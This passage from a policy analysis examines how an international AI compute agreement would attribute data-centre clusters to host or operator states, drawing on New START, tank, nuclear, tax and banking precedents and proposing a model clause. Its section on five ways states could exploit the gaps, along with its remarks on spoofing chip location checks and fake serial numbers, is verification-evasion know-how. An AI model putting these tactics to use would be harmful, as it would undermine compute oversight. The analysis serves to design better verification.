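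The incentives would also have to change before the queue could work for compute. States want to be near the front of the tax queue because they gain revenue. Under a cap on compute, going first would be a burden that a state might gladly pass on, so the first state would have to be obliged to accept it. The exception for American groups shows a further risk, that a powerful state can negotiate its way out of the later stages even when the others want its companies included.

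Arbitration requires states to agree to a result before they know it. Many refuse to do this even for taxes, and they are warier when military interests are involved. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets its members exclude disputes about military activities from compulsory settlement, and China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom have done so. Arms-control bodies usually decide by consensus, which gives each member a veto.

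Governments have occasionally let outsiders settle disputes over weapons. In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by Confederate warships built in British yards. Iran and the United States have argued over undelivered American weapons before a tribunal in The Hague that they created in 1981. Both cases were about compensation for past events, which governments can submit to outsiders more easily than control of something they still use.

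States would therefore probably refuse compulsory arbitration over government-run clusters, especially military ones. They might accept it for commercial clusters if the arbitrators could decide only which state must count a cluster, and had no power over access or what ran on the chips. Having arbitrators choose between two submitted answers would suit these disputes, because they could work from contracts and site records without seeing any models. Even so, a government close to its cap might insist on excluding its largest sites because of how much one decision could hurt it.

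## What the cases share and how states could exploit the gaps

Governments that refused binding arbitration over AI clusters would be following normal practice. Of the regimes covered so far that are in force, only some tax agreements let outsiders settle a dispute between two states even if one of them objects.

| Case | Tests that collide | Resulting error | How reports are reconciled | Who settles disputes | Did it work? |
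|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi draft hub law | Territory, operator, governing law | Either | A register would name the foreign state, apparently without capacity | No known procedure for counts | Not in force |
| US diffusion rule | Territory, company headquarters | Mostly neither, with some chips at risk of both | One agency keeps every account | The same agency | Never enforced |
| Draft AI agreement | Territory, nationality | Either | Serial numbers could expose duplicates | Executive Council, by consensus | Only a draft |
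| Tanks in Europe | Owner, territory | Mainly omission | Data exchanges and inspections | Consultative group of all members | Yes for declared weapons, no in breakaway regions |
| Nuclear material | Territory, control | Mainly omission | The IAEA pairs exports with imports | IAEA Board, with arbitration only between a state and the IAEA | Mostly |
| Emissions | Territory, buyer of the cut | Double counting of cuts, omission of transport fuel | Software compares partners' tables | Nobody, though experts recommend changes | Too early to say for cuts, no for fuel |
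| Company tax | Place of registration, place of management | Either | Tax authorities negotiate | The two authorities, sometimes arbitrators | Usually, but slowly |

The regimes with a track record have handled double counting better than omissions. Tax authorities resolve most of their disputes and the IAEA matches most shipments, but no state's total included the weapons in Nagorno-Karabakh or the fuel for international transport.

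Omissions also tended to come to light outside the reporting system. A US Senate inquiry publicised Apple's subsidiaries without a tax residence, and Azerbaijan published the estimates of Armenia's hidden tanks. Under an AI agreement, a rival government or a journalist would probably find an uncounted cluster before the officials compiling the reports did.

### One claimant or two limits, totals or lists

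Nuclear accounting makes one state responsible for each batch of material. The adapted Conventional Armed Forces in Europe treaty would have counted a tank stationed abroad under two limits, one for the state that controlled it and one for the territory where it was stationed. Using both limits spares negotiators from choosing between control and location, but every state must then file two figures. The evidence favours making one state responsible, because the IAEA has used that system for decades and the paired tank limits never took effect.

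If only the host state must report an AI cluster, the operator's state has no duty to help, even though its company has the records. Turkish law avoids this problem at Akkuyu by binding the operator directly, but a host that had agreed not to apply its own law to a cluster could not easily do the same.

Lists are better than totals because errors in totals can cancel without anyone noticing. But states still have to agree on what belongs on a list, and the Soviet Union and the other signatories of the tank treaty disagreed about this in 1990.

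### Who decides, and by when

The regimes differ most in what happens when two states cannot agree.

| Regime | Deadline | If the states still disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Draft AI agreement | 36 hours to acknowledge a concern, five days to explain | The Council acts only if all its members agree |
| Tanks in Europe | None | Each state keeps its own count |
| Nuclear material | Monthly reports, but no deadline for resolving a mismatch | The transfer stays unmatched, sometimes for decades |
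| Emission cuts | None, but a state can wait for its next regular report to make changes | The platform shows the mismatch and the figures stand |
| Tax, with arbitration | Two years | Arbitrators decide |
| Company residence under the 2017 OECD model | None | Both states can tax, and the company loses treaty reliefs |

None of these regimes is both quick and final. The draft AI agreement is quick, and tax arbitration is final.

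A long dispute usually favours the state that benefits from the existing count. The tax rules shift some of the cost onto the company, which gives it a reason to press both governments to settle. A company whose cluster is missing from the count would have no reason to do this, and might prefer the dispute to continue.

Consensus can work when the other parties have something to withhold. The Soviet Union settled the dispute over its reclassified units within seven months, probably because the tank treaty was not yet in force and other governments could refuse to ratify it. Governments lose most of that leverage once an agreement is in force.

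### New START and the 101 disputed items

New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, avoided the problem of foreign hosts by barring each party from basing these weapons outside its national territory, apart from temporary stays by bombers. The host and the operator were therefore always the same state. Each missile and heavy bomber also had a unique identifier, yet the two governments spent years arguing over the American total.

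The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011 and gave each side seven years to meet three limits. The US State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) lists them as 1,550 warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not. The dispute was about the limit of 800.

The United States met it partly by converting 56 missile tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer carry out nuclear missions. In February 2018 Russia's foreign ministry complained, according to TASS, that Washington had excluded these tubes and bombers "unilaterally" and that Russia could not confirm the results.

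Russia also objected to the omission of four underground silos that the United States used for training. The United States argued that they were not launchers under the treaty because they could not launch a missile. Rodionov, Kolodyazhnyy and Balmforth (2021) reported Russia's claim that the United States was 101 over the limit. That figure is 56 + 41 + 4, because the United States had declared exactly 800, the treaty limit. The United States replied that it complied fully and stood by its conversion procedures.

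Each side had a reasonable argument. The treaty stopped counting a converted weapon only if the other party could confirm the result. If the result was ambiguous, the converting party had to give a demonstration, but the treaty did not explicitly require the demonstration to convince the other party. It also did not require conversions to be irreversible, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* points out.

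Later evidence supports Russia's worry that the conversions could be reversed. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) cites a US Air Force estimate that restoring nuclear capability to about 30 bombers would cost $4.5 million, or $150,000 each. Of the other 11 converted bombers, ten are in storage and one was lost in an accident. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Congress provided $62 million for reopening the submarine tubes from March 2026, or about $1.1 million a tube if that covers all 56. These figures don't show that the United States broke the treaty, since a conversion could be legal and still cheap to undo.

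The Bilateral Consultative Commission, where the two governments discussed problems with the treaty, never settled the matter. Neither side could outvote the other, and no outside body could break a deadlock. A 2012 commission agreement on missile-test data, published by the US Department of Defense, referred any "unresolved questions" back to the commission.

The treaty required the commission to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise, but the pandemic kept it from meeting in 2020, according to SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute. In November 2022 Russia called off a session in Cairo the day before it was due, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Delay of Scheduled Meeting on New START Irresponsible* (2022). Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and in March it rejected an American request for an emergency session.

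Russia had some leverage in early 2021, when the treaty was about to expire, but agreed to a five-year extension although the dispute was unresolved. New START expired on 5 February 2026, exactly eight years after its limits took effect. Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026) reports that President Trump rejected a Russian proposal for an informal extension. In late September there was still no replacement, and the Kremlin was complaining that talks should already have begun (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

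A basing ban for AI chips would abolish enclave clusters, but it would be a heavy burden because American companies run so many data centres abroad. The argument over conversions could also easily return, because a serial number identifies a chip but does not determine whether it should be counted.

The draft AI agreement covers connected chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. A company could divide a cluster of 64 H100s into four unconnected groups of 16 and argue that none of them has to be registered. Reconnecting them might take little more than cables and a few hours of work.

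### Why both states might disclaim a cluster, or both claim it

New START's parties at least agreed on whose weapons they were discussing, but each state involved in an enclave cluster can also decide whether to treat the cluster as its own. A simple game shows how the purpose of the count affects that decision.

Suppose a company from state O runs a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in state H, and each state decides whether to claim it without knowing the other's choice. Under a cap, a state that claims the cluster loses room for 100,000 H100-equivalents of its own. Let that room be worth 4 points to either state. The company keeps running the cluster whichever states claim it, so the benefits of running it don't affect the comparison. Each cell gives H's payoff first and O's second.

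| Under a cap | O claims | O disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| H claims | −4, −4 | −4, 0 |
| H disclaims | 0, −4 | 0, 0 |

H and O are each 4 points better off disclaiming the cluster, whatever the other does. Both therefore disclaim it without needing to conspire, and the cluster goes uncounted.

The incentive reverses if states receive votes or quotas based on the compute they declare. Suppose H has 200,000 H100-equivalents of its own, O has 1 million and all other states together have 3 million. Each state's payoff is now its share of the vote.

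| With votes by holdings | O claims | O disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| H claims | 6.8%, 25.0% | 7.0%, 23.3% |
| H disclaims | 4.7%, 25.6% | 4.8%, 23.8% |

Each of the two states gets a larger share by claiming the cluster, whatever the other does, so it is counted twice. Both also end up with more votes than if neither had claimed it. The other states' combined share falls to 68.2%, compared with 69.8% if the cluster were counted once. This gives them a good reason to look for duplicates, which the two claimants have very little reason to do.

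An agreement that both capped compute and weighted votes by it would give a state one reason to claim a cluster and another to disclaim it. If one declaration had to serve both purposes, the state would have to decide whether the extra votes were worth the lost room under the cap. If the agreement allowed separate declarations, the state could claim the cluster for the votes and disclaim it for the cap.

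### What could change the result

The cap game depends on both states being close to their limits. A state with plenty of room under its cap loses nothing by claiming the cluster. Many European armies were similarly far enough below their ceilings to host allied tanks. Clusters are therefore most likely to go uncounted when both states are near their caps.

The risk of detection changes the game more. Suppose inspectors may find an uncounted cluster and penalise both states. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty, so a 50% chance of losing 10 points gives an expected penalty of 5. Once the expected penalty exceeds 4, a state would prefer to claim the cluster if it knew that the other would not, though it would still prefer the other state to claim it.

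If the two governments talk first, they may agree on which of them will claim the cluster. If they cannot coordinate, one solution to the game is for each to claim it with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between claiming and not claiming. That probability is 1 − 4/*E*, where *E* is the expected penalty.

| Expected penalty for each state | Chance that each state claims | Uncounted | Counted once | Counted twice |
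|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| 8 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 20 | 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% |

Larger penalties make omissions less likely, but beyond a point they mostly replace omissions with double counting. In this version of the game, the chance of a correct count never exceeds 50%, however large the penalty. The percentages are not predictions, because real governments can talk to each other, but they suggest that inspectors and fines work poorly unless the states already know which of them should report.

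Fear of losing control can also make states claim a cluster under a cap. A government may worry that leaving the cluster to the other state will make it harder to regulate the site, protect it or demand data from it later. Suppose this loss is worth 6 points, but only if the other state claims the cluster. Each state then does best by doing what the other does. Both are better off if neither claims, but H will claim if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that O will.

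A clause saying that the count does not affect anyone's legal rights would reduce this fear. Under a cap, the clause could backfire by making it safer for both states to disclaim the cluster.

Rivalry makes H more willing to expose O, as Azerbaijan exposed Armenia's hidden weapons. H still does better by disclaiming the cluster, even if it treats every point O loses as a gain for itself. But H would hesitate to expose O if the agreement left the test unclear, because inspectors might assign the cluster to H.

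Friendly governments have less reason to expose each other. Most American-run clusters abroad are probably in countries on reasonable terms with the United States, since rivals rarely invite each other's companies to run their data centres. If so, the two states involved in a typical enclave cluster would both gain under a cap by staying silent about it, and neither would want to embarrass the other.

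### Five ways to exploit the gaps

No state has exploited these gaps under an AI agreement, because no such agreement exists. The precedents below are documented, but they do not always prove bad intent, and applying them to AI clusters is an inference.

#### Choosing the test after seeing the totals

The Soviet Union reclassified army units as naval ones to keep them out of the tank treaty's count. With AI clusters, a government could calculate its total under each test and adopt the one that suited it, without moving anything.

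In the first section's example, O's total is lower when clusters are counted by territory, and H's is lower when they are counted by operator. Under a cap, each state would prefer the test that lowers its own total. If each used that test, neither would count the cluster. If a state's votes rose with its total, both would switch tests and the cluster would be counted twice. More generally, states whose companies run many clusters abroad will want a different test from states that host many foreign clusters.

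A state that chose its counting test for advantage would give itself away by changing tests between two declarations or using different tests in two agreements. It would be harder to catch if it chose the test before its first declaration, because it could present the choice as a matter of principle. The direct cost is close to nothing. The main risk is that the test becomes awkward later, for example if a host's own companies start building abroad.

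#### Moving clusters before the baseline date

The Soviet Union also moved thousands of tanks out of the treaty area before it signed. An operator could likewise ship chips out of a state before that state's first declaration and bring them back later, if the agreement allowed it.

Physically moving a cluster would be expensive. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s cost about $3.1 billion. Assuming a useful life of four years, three months out of service would waste about $200 million of that, not counting shipping and installation. The chips would also need another site with roughly 100 megawatts of power. Selling the cluster on paper to a friendly company would be far cheaper, and would work if the agreement counted compute by owner or operator.

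Customs records and a sudden fall in a site's electricity use could reveal a physical move. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to check that none leave. These checks would catch only moves made after the first count, so investigators would have to reconstruct earlier ones from sales and shipping records.

Another proposal is for chips to prove their location by how quickly they reply to servers in known places. This might reveal only a general area, but that would usually be enough to identify the host state. It would not identify the operator, and anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

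#### Changing the nominal operator

Apple moved the tax residence of one subsidiary to Jersey after Ireland changed its law. A company from the operating state could similarly hire a firm from the host state as an AI cluster's official operator while the company's own engineers kept control remotely. Operator attribution would then assign the cluster to the host state.

Investigators could ask who holds the administrator passwords, who employs the engineers and who can dismiss the local firm. Staff may also disclose a violation. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews among the methods closest to being ready, though their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A nominal operator needs few accomplices, since most employees would see only an ordinary management contract.

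The paperwork costs little, but the arrangement is risky for the company because the local firm could assert its legal claim to run the site, perhaps with its government's support. The company would therefore want a partner it could trust or replace, and investigators would look for evidence that the partner depends on the company.

#### Hosting in a non-party state

The Russian and Armenian militaries handed weapons to separatist authorities that were not bound by any arms treaty. Similarly, a company from a state that has joined an AI agreement could build a cluster in a country outside the agreement. The host would have no duty to declare the cluster, and under territorial attribution, neither would the company's home state.

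Satellites could probably find a 100-megawatt site, and chip makers' sales records could show where the hardware went. But inspectors would have no right to enter the site. They might have to rely on what Baker and colleagues call national intelligence activities, whose findings are harder for third parties to check.

The company would have to find a country that had enough electricity and that other governments were still willing to supply with chips. It would also place hardware worth billions of dollars, and perhaps its models, under the control of a government that had declined to join the agreement. That government could raise its price or seize the site once the company had no other country to move to.

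#### Prolonging a dispute

New START shows how long a state can keep its preferred count when neither side can force a decision. The United States excluded the disputed converted weapons from the total for the full eight years that the limits applied. That is not evidence that it stalled on purpose, and it was Russia that refused to meet from late 2022.

The same approach could work for an AI cluster if the cluster did not count while the dispute was open. H and O could answer every question on time and keep referring inspectors to each other. By the time anyone settled the dispute, the company might have replaced the chips, and the argument could start again over the new ones.

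A public list of open disputes, showing how long each has been open, would make the pattern visible, especially if the same two states kept appearing on it. Telling stalling from honest disagreement would be harder. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, but this would not cover a state that replies promptly but unhelpfully.

A state that delays faces few consequences until other parties respond. After Russia stopped sending data on its weapons in 2023, the United States withheld its own. The US State Department later reported that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded it by a small number at times, but that the department could not be certain.

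## Rules that would count each cluster once

A state gains from a long dispute over a cluster if the cluster counts toward nobody's total until the dispute is settled. An agreement could remove that gain by specifying in advance who must report a cluster, whose cap it counts against, and what happens while two governments disagree.

### A model clause

No government or researcher has proposed the clause below. It combines parts of the earlier regimes with a few additions, and its deadlines are only plausible values.

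1. The treaty body keeps one register entry for each cluster above the threshold. The entry gives the cluster's location, capacity and chip serial numbers, and has labels for the host state, operator, owner and main customer.
2. The host state and the operator's state must both report the cluster every quarter, as it stood on the same day, even if each thinks the other is responsible for it. Reporting a cluster does not concede any legal claim.
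3. The treaty body compares the two reports, merges them into one entry and notifies both states of any difference within 10 days.
4. Under any cap, the cluster counts toward the state that accepts it. The two states may divide it by written agreement if their shares add up to 100%.
5. If both states claim the cluster, it counts toward the host state.
6. If neither state accepts the cluster within 30 days of a notice, its full capacity counts against both states' caps until they agree or a panel decides.
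7. The first reports describe each cluster as it stood on a baseline date before negotiations began, and list every later move or sale.
8. If the states still disagree 90 days after the notice, either may ask a panel to choose between their two submitted answers within 30 days. A state may exclude its government's own clusters from this procedure, but they then keep counting against both caps.

The world total is calculated only from the capacity in each entry, so the labels in part 1, like the suppliers' labels on uranium, do not add to it.

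Part 2 follows the adapted tank treaty, under which owner and host would both have reported the same tanks. A cluster is then left out of the count only if both states fail to report it. If each state independently missed one cluster in ten, both would miss the same cluster one time in a hundred. The real rate would be higher, because both states would tend to miss the same small clusters.

The tie-breaker in part 5 matters mainly when states gain votes or benefits from a larger total. It favours the host because a company can change a cluster's operator with a contract but has to move the chips to change the host.

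The baseline date in part 7 has to be early so that states have little time to move hardware before it is counted. The Soviet Union spent almost two years moving tanks out of the area covered by the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe before it signed. The body overseeing the compute treaty would check the first reports against sales and shipping records.

A dispute over a commercial cluster would end within 120 days of the notice. At the current pace, the computing power sold each quarter would grow by about 35% in that time, whereas it would grow roughly eightfold during an average tax dispute.

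### Banking statistics with two labels

The clause also needs a definition of the operator's state, and international banking has a usable one. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has collected "locational banking statistics" since 1964. Each bank reports to an authority in the country where it is located, usually the central bank. That authority adds up the reports and sends the national totals to the Bank for International Settlements.

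The figures also carry a nationality label. The Bank for International Settlements (2019) defines a bank's nationality as the country where its controlling parent is incorporated, so the figures that a German bank's London branch reports in the United Kingdom are labelled German.

The Bank (2024) gives the example of a loan from a German bank's London office to a borrower in Brazil. Several sets of statistics include the loan, and each groups it differently.

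| Statistics | Shows lender's location | Shows lender's nationality | Shows borrower's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locational, by residence | UK | no | Brazil |
| Locational, by nationality | UK | Germany | no |
| Consolidated | no | Germany | Brazil |
| Enhanced locational, since 2013 | UK | Germany | Brazil |

Nobody adds these sets together, so the loan can appear in all of them without inflating any total. A compute register could likewise give separate totals by host and by operator. In the first section's example, a company from state O ran a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in state H. The register would show 300,000 for H and 1 million for O when sorted by host, and 200,000 for H and 1.1 million for O when sorted by operator. Both sums are 1.3 million because they come from the same entries.

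The second label has proved useful where business moves offshore. In the 1970s, banks expanded in the Caribbean and other offshore centres, which central banks knew very little about. Several responded by asking their banks to include offshore business in head-office reports, and the consolidated statistics began this way. Aldasoro, Hardy and colleagues (2026) still use the nationality data in *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* to show who ultimately borrows and lends through such centres.

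If an investment company or a carmaker owns a bank, the Bank normally gives that bank the nationality of the highest company in the group that financial regulators supervise. An AI agreement would need a different test, since no regulator supervises AI companies in this way. The guidelines provide a separate "consortium bank" code for banks with no single controlling parent. When authorities disagree about a subsidiary, the Bank shares what it knows about each bank's nationality and helps them discuss the case.

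This is weaker evidence for an AI register than it may look. The Bank receives national totals, not entries for individual loans, and the statistics don't limit anyone's lending, so governments have little reason to fight over how lending is classified. The system also took decades to build, and countries can stop reporting suddenly. Its members' banks held about half of the world's cross-border bank assets in 1977 and 93% in 2016. According to the Bank's *Reporting countries* page, Saudi Arabia began reporting in late 2017, and Russia's data stopped after 28 February 2022.

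### Four ways to charge a cap

The labels show which states are connected to a cluster, but negotiators must still decide whose cap it counts against. Suppose H has a cap of 300,000 H100-equivalents and O has a cap of 1.1 million, so either has just enough room for the cluster. The table gives the results in thousands.

| What counts | H's total | O's total | What H can add | What O can add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
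| Clusters a state hosts | 300 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Clusters a state's companies operate | 200 | 1,100 | 100 | 0 |
| Both, under separate limits | 300 hosted, 200 operated | 1,000 hosted, 1,100 operated | 100, but only in O | 100, but only if H's companies run them |
| An equal split | 250 | 1,050 | 50 | 50 |

Counting a cluster only against the host's cap suits O, whose companies can then expand abroad without using O's cap. O's rivals would object that O could add compute through friendly states. Hosts might also object because foreign companies would fill their caps, though hosts can refuse building permits or charge those companies for space under the cap.

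If the cluster counts only toward the operator's state, H can host foreign data centres and still build its own. The United States would probably resist this rule, since counting clusters this way would raise its share of the world's AI compute from 72% to about 88%, by the rough estimates in the first section. Negotiators could offset the increase with a higher US cap, but the next American-run data centre abroad would still count against that cap.

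Separate limits on hosting and operating are the strictest option. In the example, H has reached its hosting limit and O its operating limit, so neither can add a cluster of its own at home. The two can expand only if H's companies build in O. Other states would like this option because neither H nor O could escape a limit by moving one role abroad. H and O would both dislike it. The closest precedent, the paired tank ceilings, never took effect.

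A split gives each state something, but 50,000 is 17% of H's cap and less than 5% of O's. The two governments would also have to negotiate over each cluster and decide who removes chips if one state exceeds its cap. This seems manageable for a few large projects that need a bilateral agreement anyway, but it would be tedious for hundreds of ordinary data centres.

Counting each cluster toward the host state's total is the best default if the parties will accept it. It doesn't require finding out who controls a company, and nuclear accounting has worked in much the same way for decades. Parts 4 to 6 of the clause cover the more likely case, in which the parties cannot agree on one rule for every cluster.

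### Charging an unclaimed cluster to both states

Part 6 is the most demanding part of the clause. A loose precedent is the tax rule under which a company stays resident in two states until their tax authorities agree. A delay under that rule brings the states revenue, but a delay under Part 6 would reduce the room both have under their caps.

In the claim-or-disclaim game, the room the cluster would use up was worth 4 points to each state, and both did best by disclaiming the cluster. Parts 5 and 6 change the payoffs as follows, with H's payoff listed first.

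| Under the clause | O claims | O disclaims |
|---|---|---|
| H claims | −4, 0 | −4, 0 |
| H disclaims | 0, −4 | −4, −4 |

Previously, if both states disclaimed the cluster, neither lost any points. Now they lose 8 points between them, compared with 4 under any agreement. If they split the cluster equally, each loses 2 points, so both have a reason to negotiate.

But the rule doesn't make either state eager to accept the whole cluster. If H expects O to disclaim it, H loses 4 points whether or not it accepts, so it has no reason to accept. A small surcharge on unclaimed clusters would give it one. If an unclaimed cluster counted at 110% of its capacity, H would lose 4.4 points by disclaiming it and 4 by accepting it, though H would still prefer O to accept it.

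Part 6 also offsets the risk that protecting legal claims, as part 2 does, would encourage both states to disclaim a cluster.

The rule deliberately charges a disputed cluster against both states' caps. The register would still list the cluster once, at 100,000, and show the correct world total of 1.3 million. Only the total charged against the caps would be too high, at 1.4 million. This could be unfair to a state with little room left, which might exceed its cap without adding a chip. The charge should therefore block new clusters without putting the state in breach. It should also have no effect on votes, because otherwise both states would gain from leaving the dispute open.

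Hosts have a better complaint, because the cluster takes up a third of H's cap but only 9% of O's. O can wait for a resolution and H cannot, so H might agree to count the cluster against its own cap just to end the dispute. For new sites, H can protect itself by refusing to connect a data centre to the grid until O has agreed in writing whose cap it will count against. H has less leverage over clusters that are already running, and negotiators might give those a longer grace period.

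False accusations are the most serious problem. Suppose H hosts and runs a cluster but reports that a company from O runs it. The cluster counts against H's cap anyway, so H loses nothing by lying, but the lie could take 100,000 from O's cap. The treaty body should therefore start the 30 days only when it has some evidence of O's role, such as a management contract or payroll records. If the panel later finds the report false, the same capacity could count against H a second time, for as long as it wrongly counted against O. However, if evidence is required, a state whose company does run the cluster could delay the count against its cap by withholding records.

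### Testing the clause on harder cases

The table applies the clause to clusters that caused trouble under simpler rules.

| Case | Who must report | Whose cap it uses | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Private Hub | Saudi Arabia and the guest country | The state named in their agreement | Saudi officials cannot check the chips |
| Saudi Extended Hub with an operator from a third state | Saudi Arabia and the operator's state | Either, or a split | The guest country has no duty to report |
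| Saudi Virtual Hub with a Saudi-owned provider | Saudi Arabia | Saudi Arabia | None for the count |
| Joint venture of companies from two states | The host and both operators' states | One of them, or a split | Three governments can hold out |
| Cluster in a non-party state | The operator's state | The operator's state | The operator may also come from a non-party |
| New operator in mid-year | The host, with the old and then the new operator's state | The previous state, until another accepts | Companies may time the handover |

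The earlier example of a Saudi data centre with three types of hub shows why each hub needs its own entry. Declarations for the data centre ranged from 10,000 to 220,000 H100-equivalents. Under the clause, it would have one entry for each hub and one for the ordinary section, and the four would add up to the correct total of 100,000.

For a Private Hub, the guest country would have to supply the serial numbers, since Saudi officials could not routinely enter. The bilateral agreement would also have to allow in the treaty body's inspectors. For an Extended Hub, the register could add a label for the guest country without counting any of the compute toward that country's total. A Virtual Hub is simple unless the provider is a Saudi subsidiary of a foreign company. If an American cloud company controlled the provider, for example, the United States would be the operator's state, and both governments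 would have to report.

The clause needs one change to cover a cluster in H run by a joint venture between companies from O and a third state, P. Part 6 does not specify how to treat two operators' states if all three states disclaim the cluster. Counting the full 100,000 against each state would produce a total of 300,000. It would be fairer to treat O and P as one side, counting 50,000 against each of them and 100,000 against H. The banks' consortium code is a useful precedent for labelling joint ventures, but it does not divide anything between states.

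If O's company builds in a state outside the agreement, O is the only party with a duty to report and the only one that part 6 can charge. If the operator also comes from outside the agreement, the clause fails. Negotiators could provide for the duty to pass in that case to the owner's state and then to the main customer's state, much as the global minimum tax passes on an unused right to tax. The last step would rarely work because customers are hard to identify.

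A cluster should not go uncounted when its operator changes. If it counts toward O and a company from P takes over on 1 July, it should keep counting toward O until P or H accepts it, just as the sender of uranium stays responsible for it until the receiver takes over. The Bank's guidance for the banking statistics lists a change in a bank's nationality as a reason to report a "break in series", with values before and after the change. A similar entry in the compute register would show that 100,000 H100-equivalents had moved between accounts without any chips moving between buildings.

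The caps would have to apply every day. If the treaty body checked them only at the end of the year, O's company could hand the cluster to a foreign partner on 30 December and take it back on 2 January.

### Where the clause still fails

Part 6 can apply only to clusters that the treaty body knows about, and it may give friendly governments a reason not to report them. If H and O report the cluster and split it, each loses 2 points. If they hide it, each loses 4 points, but only if somebody finds it. Hiding it therefore has a lower expected loss when the chance of discovery is below 50%, which may well be true of sites too small for satellites to find reliably.

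A penalty for hiding a cluster would help. The agreement could also count the whole cluster against the state that failed to report it, so that each government would worry about the other reporting first. But this rule would make false reports more tempting, and allies might trust each other enough to stay silent anyway.

Companies could also stay below the reporting threshold. Scher and colleagues make this harder by counting chips in the same place as one cluster even if no cable connects them. A company with 64 H100s could still avoid reporting, but it would have to go to the inconvenience of spreading them over several sites, keeping links between machines to 25 gigabits per second or less, and not running joint workloads.

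Naming a false operator does less harm under this rule than under a pure operator rule, because the host must report the cluster whoever runs it. The cluster would still appear in the world total, though it might be attributed to the wrong state. In disputed territory such as Nagorno-Karabakh, governments might not even agree on which state is the host.

A government may also ignore the charge. Part 6 puts pressure only on states that intend to respect their caps or expect other parties to respond if they exceed them.

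### What chip registries, location checks and meters can add

Technology could help establish the facts behind a register entry. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Physical inspection is available now. Chip registries and software-based location checks need engineering work but no basic research, while meters built into chips still need research and development.

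Researchers have proposed chip registries for several years. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) made unique chip identifiers and a registry the first phase of an agreement on advanced chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes a global registry in its plan for pausing dangerous AI training. Owner labels would be easier to fill in than location labels, since the data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite trace far more chips to an owner than to a building.

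*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests a way to test such a registry. The US export agency would pick serial numbers at random and give the chips' users 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A treaty body could do the same with its own offices. If 5% of a cluster's chips were missing, a random request for 60 of the cluster's chips would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

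Such requests should not disrupt a data centre much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which technicians replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults.

Checking serial numbers works only if the hardware carrying them is genuine. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the scheme used non-working copies of servers with fake serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors. Inspectors could guard against this by switching on a sample of chips and having each confirm its identity with a secret key stored inside it.

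The same keys make possible the location checks mentioned in the previous section, which time a chip's answers to servers in known places. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so an answer that arrives after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 km. In Europe that circle could include several countries, and the treaty body would need more servers to narrow it down. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. (Ansari, citing the same underlying study, gives less than $1 million over several years for the whole system.)

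Location checks cannot track chips in a crate or warehouse, because the chips have to be running and online. An operator can also delay a chip's replies to make it seem farther away, or tamper with the servers that time those replies.

Nvidia has software that can show where its chips are, but data-centre operators have to opt in (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). The proposed US Chip Security Act would require some form of location check on exported chips. In March 2026 the chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told a congressman that it could meet them.

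The Chip Security Act may soon become law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. The Act is probably one of them, since it was among three such bills under consideration in November. The committee version, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the US government a year to impose the requirement and let officials choose between location signals, inspections and other methods. Rehman objects that the inspections need only be "periodic", which could give companies time to move chips before a visit.

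An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), took the operator's nationality into account. A company headquartered in the United States could certify that it still had all its chips, provided it kept secure control of them and ran them itself, and its certification could replace an independent location check. A treaty body could not rely on such a certification, because O's government and O's company might both want to hide the cluster.

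Meters would show how much work the chips do. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Ansari notes that engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Secure meters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. A software alternative might come sooner. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes timed calculations that a chip can finish promptly only if it does them itself, which would help show how busy it is.

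Usage data could support what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, which means showing that a data centre's declared work leaves too little chip time for a prohibited project. A thousand chips running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If inspectors can verify how 700,000 of those were used, at most 20,000 remain for anything else. The same data could help divide a cluster between customers if an agreement ever counted compute by customer.

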